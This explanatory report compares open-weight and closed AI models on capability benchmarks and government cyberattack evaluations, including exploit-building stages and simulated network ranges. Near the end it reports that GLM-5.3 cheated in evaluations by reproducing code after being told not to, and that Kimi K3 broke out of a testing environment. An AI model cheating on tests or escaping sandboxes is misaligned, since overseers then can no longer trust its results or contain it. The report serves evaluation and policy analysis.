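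CAISI can't observe a model's ability (θ) or a task's difficulty (δ) directly, so it takes the results of many models on many tasks and finds the values of θ and δ that fit them best. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

The models don't all have to take the same tests. Suppose a later model came out 200 points ahead of an early one on a 2024 test, and a new model came out 260 points ahead of the later one on a 2026 test. The method then places the new model 460 points above the early one, even though the two have no test in common. CAISI keeps results from older benchmarks, such as Cybench and MMLU-Pro, in its calculations, which helps connect models in this way. However, an error in a connecting result shifts the placement of every model beyond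 it.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every θ and every δ would leave all the probabilities unchanged. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point gap means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 400-point gain would take a model with a 50% chance of success from odds of 1 to odds of 10, which is a 91% chance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability, which cannot be right, since ten times 50% is more than 100%.

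### What a gap of 460 points means

CAISI gave V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260, each with a 95% margin of error of 28 points. The difference of 460 points corresponds to an odds ratio of:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

Task difficulty cancels out of this calculation, so under the statistical model, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times V4 Pro's on every task. The gap between their probabilities of success still varies a lot with difficulty.

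| GPT-5.5's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's odds | V4 Pro's odds (divided by 14.1) | V4 Pro's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 7.0 | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

A user might barely notice the difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on a task that GPT-5.5 almost always solves, but V4 Pro should fail more than half the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten.

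The published benchmark averages show a much smaller ratio. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%, or odds of 3.55 and 0.79, a ratio of about 4.5.

Most of the discrepancy could come from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, GPT-5.5 might solve 98% of the easy ones and 58% of the hard ones, for an average of 78%. If V4 Pro's odds of solving each task are one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's, it solves 78% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, for an average of 43%. The odds ratio calculated from the two averages is only 4.6, although it is 14 on every task. Very easy and very hard tasks bring the averages closer together because both models get similar results on them.

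This invented benchmark's scores are so close to the real ones that PortBench gives no reason to reject CAISI's model. The match does not confirm the model either, because the difficulty of PortBench's tasks isn't public. PortBench also gives partial credit based on how many hidden checks a program passes, while the formula describes tasks that an AI model either solves or fails.

The results on SWE-Bench Verified, the public set of software bugs, fit the formula less well. GPT-5.5 scored 81% and V4 Pro 74%, so GPT-5.5's overall odds of fixing a bug were only about 1.5 times V4 Pro's. The formula implies 14 times the odds on each bug, which is consistent with these scores only if the great majority of the bugs are either easy for both models or too hard for both. That may be the case, but V4 Pro may also be relatively better at fixing bugs than at other tasks, which a formula with one ability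 per model cannot represent.

### From a score to a number of months

CAISI measures V4 Pro's lag by finding when the best American model had about the same score. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, in August 2025. On CAISI's chart, the lag is the horizontal distance from V4 Pro's point back to the American frontier.

If a tester measures the lag from the first closed model to match an open model's score, a small difference in that score can change the result by months, because the best closed models improve in jumps. Suppose one closed model scores 800 in January and the next scores 900 in June. An open model released in September would be eight months behind if it scored 799, but only three months behind if it scored 801, because the January model would no longer match it.

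CAISI also fits a straight trend line to each country's frontier models, which smooths out the jumps. A model counts as frontier if it outscores every earlier model from the same country. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI started the lines with OpenAI's o1, which it considers the point when frontier models began to support reasoning. In the V4 Pro evaluation, the American line led the Chinese one by roughly eight months, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and V4 Pro.

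The margin of error on V4 Pro's score has little effect on the eight-month estimate. If the American frontier rose from about 800 in August 2025 to 1260 by the end of April 2026, it gained between 50 and 60 points a month, so V4 Pro's 28-point margin equals about two weeks of progress. Any serious error in the estimate is more likely to come from the choice of tests and the trend lines fitted to the scores.

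### The scores behind the two estimates

The table combines the results of both assessments, as percentages. The scores for GPT-5.5 were the same in each, apart from rounding.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32, partly estimated | 39 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 41 | – | – | 21 |
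| PortBench (rewriting programs; private) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
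| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 98 |

GLM-5.2 came out about two months after V4 Pro. CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, which put it about six months behind the best closed models, compared with eight months for V4 Pro. But GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have very similar scores, so the smaller gap may not reflect quick progress. GLM-5.2 was at most about two points better at mathematics, science or fixing bugs, and on PortBench it was about two points worse, well within the margins of error. Its only clear lead in the table is seven points on the hacking puzzles, where V4 Pro's score is uncertain.

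The set of tests had also changed. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did badly, is not among the 15 benchmarks that CAISI used for GLM-5.2's overall score, and ExploitBench is new. Some of the two-month improvement may therefore be due to the change in tests. CAISI could settle this by recalculating V4 Pro's lag with the July benchmarks.

### DeepSeek's parity and CAISI's eight months

According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. But CAISI gave Opus 4.6 a score of 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro, which means Opus 4.6 had roughly three times the odds of solving a given task.

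CAISI's measurements support DeepSeek's claim on many of the public tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and five behind on SWE-Bench Verified. The large gaps, of 14 to 17 points, were on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report included.

V4 Pro also scored three to eleven points higher than GPT-5, the model CAISI matched it with, on SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA, SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025, based on GPT-5's scores in CAISI's December 2025 evaluation. Unless changes in the test settings explain these gaps, GPT-5 must have offset them with higher scores on other tests. The eight-month figure therefore depends heavily on benchmarks for which CAISI's write-up doesn't list GPT-5's scores.

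DeepSeek may have trained its model on public benchmark questions or very similar material, which could explain the difference. CAISI describes PortBench and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set as held-out and uncontaminated, so a model could not have gained much on them from seeing the answers beforehand. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* makes a similar complaint about open-weight releases in general, comparing benchmarks to take-home tests that are fairly easy to cheat on.

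Training on the answers cannot be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The three benchmarks may require skills that V4 Pro lacks, such as working through a long task with tools or finding an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The mathematics tests are also saturated, with every model in the table scoring above 90%. CAISI's results show that V4 Pro's ability is uneven but do not show that DeepSeek cheated.

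The hacking score is also less reliable than the others because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond's 285 challenges and used IRT to estimate the 32%. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but the estimate will be inaccurate if V4 Pro's hacking ability doesn't follow the pattern that IRT assumes.

### How much weight each test gets

CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five fields it tested in May and split that weight equally among the field's benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks in its V4 Pro table, ARC-AGI-2 gets a fifth of the total weight because it is the only test of abstract reasoning. CTF-Archive-Diamond also gets a fifth, PortBench gets a tenth, and each of the three mathematics contests gets a fifteenth.

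The three tests on which V4 Pro fell far behind Opus 4.6 therefore have half the weight together, although they are only a third of the list. (CAISI also fits results from older benchmarks, so the effective shares may differ somewhat.) Someone who wants a model for scientific questions would find this too harsh on V4 Pro. But weighting every benchmark equally would give a third of the total to three similar mathematics contests, on which almost any recent model does well. Neither weighting is neutral, but CAISI's is easier to defend.

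It would be a more serious problem if CAISI had chosen its tests after seeing the results, because an American government office has an obvious interest in finding American models ahead. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, it could not have dropped a test because DeepSeek did well on it. But outsiders have only CAISI's word for this, and a suite fixed in advance can still be unrepresentative or happen to favour one side.

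If CAISI published a dated list of benchmarks and their weights before each evaluation, others could check the commitment. It could do this even for private tests, since a test's name and weight reveal none of its questions. Such a list would also have made the change of tests between May and July easier to interpret.

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of it and a fuller account of the IRT method, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing research. The questions are also better protected from DeepSeek than from OpenAI and Anthropic, because CAISI had to test those two companies' models through cloud services. There is no evidence that either company has trained on the questions. CAISI could reassure readers by publishing two estimates of the lag, one with its private tests and one without. If the two were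 close, the secrecy of the tests would matter much less.

### One ability for uneven skills

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the best closed models overall but about four months behind in hacking, the field that worries security officials most. Overall, it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, for which CAISI fitted a separate IRT model, it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026. An official who planned around the overall figure would have overestimated the lag in hacking by about two months. In *Import AI 465*, Clark quotes a separate UK AISI estimate that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

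CAISI says it chose the one-ability version of IRT because it is simple and predicts well. More elaborate versions account for some tasks separating strong models from weak ones more sharply than other tasks do, or give each model several abilities, but they need more data to fit. A single score is also easier to explain to a minister. CAISI already publishes a separate chart for cyber, and it could do the same for software and science without changing the method.

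The trend lines rest on further assumptions. Each line is fitted only to those of the 35 models that set a national record. CAISI's shaded band around each line shows which other straight lines would fit the data at the 95% level, but it does not cover the possibility that progress is not a straight line. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 by the end of April, which suggests that the American frontier made more than half of its 460-point gain in less than three months. If progress has sped up, a single straight line gives the wrong date for any score near the point where the pace changed.

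A score can also be based on limited testing. When UK AISI and CAISI placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on their cyber chart in July, they had only its results on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the scores for other models came from more tasks in more areas of hacking. They therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin accounts only for luck on the 41 tasks, not for how the model would have done on kinds of hacking that nobody tested. The assessment, which the offices updated on 12 August, has no overall score for Kimi K3.

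### Estimates from outside government

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. On that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

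Others have put the lag at several months. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier in July, with a median guess of six. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

| Model | Estimate from | Lag | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
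| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its results | About 2 months | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, against the nearest American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | One IRT score across five fields, Chinese against American models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months | One IRT score without ARC-AGI-2, matched to GPT-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | About 4 months | IRT score for hacking only, matched to Opus 4.6 |
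| Kimi K3 | thezvi | At least 4 months, probably 6 | One analyst's judgement of overall capability |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days | Progress Index, on the day the weights came out |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days | The same |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | 175 days | The same |
| Chinese open-weight models | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4 months | Chinese open-weight models against frontier American ones |

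Raschka puts Kimi K3 about three months behind the best closed models, while thezvi guesses six months. Both can be reasonable because they treat test scores differently. Raschka's figure comes from an index that uses the scores without adjustment. Thezvi lengthened his estimate because he thinks Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use. He thinks this is partly because its published scores come from running it at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than its rivals use in similar tests. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, suspects that Moonshot tuned the model to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability. Moonshot itself said that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

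The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Using the earlier date shortens Raschka's lag from 64 days to 52. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lag measured from when a closed company first has a capability would be longer, and more useful to a government that tests models before launch.

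Kimi reached the American level 64 days after the closed model did. EconoTimes also misread Raschka's number when it reported that Kimi got there "within 93 days". That figure was the age of the closed model's score on 3 December, 29 days after Kimi matched it.

### Is the gap closing?

The difference between 64 and 93 days matters when judging whether open models are catching up. The lag is shortest on the day a new open-weight model takes the lead among open models, and it grows by a day every day until a better one arrives. As thezvi puts it, Chinese developers look one day further behind each day without a release, then seem to catch up all at once. Kimi K3 began 95 days behind at the end of July. If no other open model had overtaken it, it would have been about 195 days behind when its successor's weights came out in November and cut the lag to 64 days. Journalists who write about the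 gap after each release will therefore always find it unusually small. Showing a lasting change requires comparing one release day with another or averaging the lag over a whole year.

In Raschka's figures, the lag on release day rose from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The K3.1 Pro lag is only seven days shorter than Llama's was more than two years earlier. These are selected flagship releases, so a different selection might show another pattern.

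CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from about eight months in April 2026 to about six in June, though the tests differed. UK AISI found a smaller lag in cyber capabilities than it had found through most of 2025. Thezvi notes that Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure from the research group Epoch AI, was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. Kimi K3 therefore continued the earlier pace of progress on that index without speeding it up, and whether China is catching up depends on whether its trend line is steeper than the American one.

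The gap in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows. Suppose the American frontier gains 30 points a month on CAISI's scale, and open models are ten months behind. The gap is then 300 points, which gives the best closed model about 5.6 times the best open model's odds of completing a task. If the frontier speeds up to 60 points a month and the lag falls to seven months, the gap widens to 420 points and the odds ratio doubles to about 11. Thezvi makes this point about Kimi K3, which he thinks is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, though each month now brings more progress. People who say the gap is shrinking and people who say it is growing can therefore both be right. A government needs the lag in months to know how long it has to prepare, while the gap in points matters more to a company deciding which model to buy.

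Rankings on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also mislead because, as Raschka notes, its tests change between versions, which is why he used the Progress Index instead. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind the top closed American model. EconoTimes puts the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 or 47 on the index of the same name, 11 or 12 points behind, but this does not mean that Moonshot's models got worse. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November that Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index so that developers could not train on most of it. The same article said that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed again that week. Its main evidence was that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a finance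 research benchmark, but a model can lead in one field and still be several months behind overall.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) objects to measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because old tests become too easy to separate new models and new tests are too hard to separate old ones. Item response theory (IRT) reduces this problem by linking tests from different years, but it assumes that they all measure the same underlying ability. A 2024 model that answered exam questions well and a 2026 model that can work alone for hours may differ in more than their level of a single ability.

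Cloutier and colleagues also look at what people can do with the models. They say that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a lag measured in months would not show this kind of change. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95, a modest improvement, yet only the newer model was good enough for the work. The same applies to harmful capabilities, because an open-weight model that can carry out a particular attack can do so even if a closed model is eight months ahead.

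## What can open-weight models do in a cyberattack?

By July 2026, the best open-weight model could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network without human help. It could not turn a known browser flaw into a full takeover, but an open-weight model released in August could. Much of the evidence comes from UK AISI and CAISI, which have published more results on hacking than on any other dangerous ability of open-weight models.

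Neither office explains this emphasis, but hacking is unusually easy to test. A program can check whether an attack worked, and testers can run the attack on simulated machines, where it harms nobody. Biological abilities are harder to test. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a set of sensitive biological questions, but it records only whether the model answers and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct. UK AISI has also tracked cyber abilities since 2023, so it has had time to build tests for them.

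### Single skills, browser flaws and a whole network

UK AISI's 70 narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a piece of software does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking encryption. The 18 easiest tasks are followed by 25 for an apprentice with about one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and the eight hardest. A model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each attempt.

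*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests in much more detail how well models can build exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. It uses 41 flaws that Google has already fixed in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. This is hard even for professionals, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

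Lee and Brumley divide the work into five stages with 16 "flags" in total, each for something the model has shown it can do. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags a model captures. The last column is based on the assumption that all 16 flags apply to every flaw.

| Stage | What the model has to do | Flags | Score if it gets this far on every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the code | Run the lines that the fix changed | 2 | 12.5% |
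| Trigger the flaw | Make the vulnerable version crash or behave differently from the fixed one | 3 | 31% |
| Gain control inside the sandbox | Read, change and forge data in the walled-off memory V8 uses | 4 | 56% |
| Get out of the sandbox | Read and change memory anywhere in the program | 5 | 87.5% |
| Take over | Redirect the program and run the attacker's own code | 2 | 100% |

A model could therefore score 31% by using every flaw to crash V8 without gaining any control over it. The grading is automatic and hard to cheat. To test whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the model's code returns it.

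The third test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model has to carry out a whole attack, which involves exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally copying sensitive data from a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens.

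The range is easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee or break in from outside. Nobody is defending the network, security software doesn't block the model, and it isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers deliberately left a route to the database.

### UK AISI's measurement of the cyber lag

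In July 2026, UK AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had chosen because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released. It found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on the narrow tasks | Gap | Result on The Last Ones | Gap |
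|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | As far as Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Not as far as Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last entry does not fit the headline range. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4 Pro and, according to UK AISI, was already behind the best models in hacking. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, so on this test it trailed the best closed models by more than seven months. Someone who reads only the headline would overestimate how well V4 Pro handles a long attack.

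The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 has better support. The match with Opus 4.6 held in all four difficulty bands, and CAISI found the same match using a different set of hacking tests. When UK AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 of its tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, the closest closed models stayed the same.

UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell from a model's progress why the model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a very long plan. The difference matters to defenders because better software around the model might fix the second problem without a new model.

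The comparison with 2025 is harder to check, because UK AISI did not publish that year's results for each model. The gap probably narrowed, but the 2026 range comes from only two models, too few to show that the gap will keep narrowing.

### Matching models instead of fitting a line

UK AISI measures these gaps by finding the closed model whose results are closest to the open model's and counting the months between their release dates. Clark puts the gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 at 4.3 months.

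Unlike CAISI's trend lines, this method does not assume steady progress, and its result is easy to explain because it compares two real models. However, there may be no closed model with a similar score. On the narrow tasks, Clark places V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November. UK AISI matched it with Opus 4.5, which gives a gap of five months, whereas matching it with GPT-5 would have given about eight.

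Both 2026 open models also matched closed models from before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps. A model that is four months behind today could still need a year to reach the next level.

### What an attack costs

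At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. UK AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

| Pair | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
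| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

For the price of one range run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. The extra runs help only if some get further than V4 Pro's average, which was poor. On the easier tasks, both models always succeed, so an attacker would save money by using V4 Pro. These costs are estimates because UK AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services.

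### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July, a week after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 and before it published the weights, UK AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. They tested it on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The table also shows earlier results for two closed models. Their results on The Last Ones come from AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarises UK AISI's tests.

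| Model | ExploitBench score | Full exploits, out of 41 | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | 0 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | 0 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | – | – | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview (closed, April 2026) | 57% | 18 | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Most cyber-capable US models (closed, average) | 76% | 20 | 28.5 | Up to 7 in 10 |

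Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading closed models. Its average on The Last Ones was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was released a little over five months earlier. Simply matching the two models would put Kimi K3's lag on that test near the middle of UK AISI's range. On ExploitBench it was much further behind the leading closed models. It scored 32%, about what a model would get by triggering every flaw and going no further, and it never managed to run its own code in V8.

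Kimi K3's single complete run of The Last Ones matters more than the averages. The two offices had previously reported only closed models finishing it. They concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. But one success in ten attempts is a very rough measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A failed attempt on the range only uses up tokens, but the first failure against a company with a security team might alert someone.

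In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) presented the assessment as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. The assessment is evidence against the idea that Kimi K3 had caught up with the best American models. It is less reassuring for a small company, whose risk depends on whether an attacker's model can break into its network, even if better models exist.

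GLM-5.2 scored 24% here but 21.4% in CAISI's own report. The reason isn't stated, but it may be that the settings differed. For that report, CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in UK AISI's testing software and turned on AutoNudge, a feature that presumably prompts a model to continue when it stops. Lee and Brumley found that coaching a model during a task can help or hurt, depending on the model. The eight-point difference between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 is safer to use because both scores come from the same assessment.

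The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of this practice, known as distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's outputs would contain few good examples of hacking. The theory fits the results, but so does a simpler explanation, that Moonshot did not train Kimi K3 much on hacking. Axios reported that Z.ai did train its next model on hacking, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

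### GLM-5.3 and the first full exploits

That model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai introduced in August. At launch, Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can use a known flaw to crash a program, which is only the second of ExploitBench's five stages. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored below both models on ExploitBench.

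Anthropic's tests showed more about the later stages. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic also ran 100 tasks from a private benchmark on taking control of programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none of them.

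Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in showing that a rival's open model is dangerous. However, its result also puts GLM-5.3 level with Anthropic's own model, which does not favor Anthropic, and anyone with the weights can repeat the ExploitBench test. Anthropic's percentages are not comparable with the earlier counts. Lee and Brumley recorded full exploits by Mythos Preview for 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%, while Anthropic recorded them in 14% of attempts. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each flaw, a flaw that the model exploited once would add one success in 410 attempts to Anthropic's count, but might count as one of the 41 in a tally of flaws. Differences in setup could also have contributed to the gap.

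Anthropic's account of its own tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), notes that CAISI published a separate assessment of the model on 17 September, about 20 days after the weights came out. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's longer estimate of the lag for open-weight models, six to seven months, which is based on an index combining several hacking benchmarks.

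Four months before GLM-5.3's release was April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. Six or seven months before the release was January or February, before the April jump. The two estimates therefore differ on whether an open-weight model has caught up with that jump. Anthropic's ExploitBench result supports CAISI's four-month estimate, at least for building exploits from known flaws, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks on whole networks.

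The best published evidence on multi-stage attacks comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI security. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the company's best result for an open-weight model. In a different test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) makes clear that this happened in evaluations separate from the attack scenarios, so it does not invalidate the three successes. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations too, so testers have to review what a model did as well as count its successes.

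### Help for a human attacker

The government results described so far measure a model working alone. An attacker can also use a model as an assistant, stepping in when it gets stuck. Anthropic tried this with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model. Researchers gave it public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and it combined the two into a single exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. In another session, researchers used the full model to find previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. The model combined these flaws into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page.

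These researchers were skilled, so their results may not apply to beginners. But the sessions show why a low score for autonomous hacking does not guarantee safety. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did badly on The Last Ones, yet the company's models are popular with hackers. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said attackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

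UK AISI's scores may also be slightly too low as a measure of what an open-weight model can do alone. In its July study, the institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, whereas an attacker with the weights can spend months adjusting the model and its tools for one kind of attack.

### A harder range, and the tests still missing

The Last Ones is becoming too easy to test the best closed models well. They averaged 28.5 of its 32 steps in July. On 1 December, UK AISI published results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not build in a route for the attacker. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to solve it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack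 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zero Energy still had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. The closed models also ran without their cyber safeguards. Even so, the best closed models had progressed well beyond the network that Kimi K3 finished once in ten tries. UK AISI has not published a result for any open-weight model on Zero Energy, so outsiders don't know how far one would get.

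The fuller assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI promised was also missing from its list of publications in late November, although TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has released the weights. Kimi K3's results on the 70 narrow tasks therefore remain unpublished, and the estimate of its cyber lag is based on one benchmark and one range. Ding and Anderson also report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment, although it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

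Newer models may be worse at hacking even if they are better at other tasks. Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in November, and Tencent did the same with its Hy4 model. China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. If the reductions worked, the cyber lag could grow while the overall lag shrinks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall lag of 64 days would be a poor guide to its danger. By December 2026, neither the UK nor the US office appeared to have published a test of either model that could show whether the reductions worked.

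## What do tests of the published version miss?

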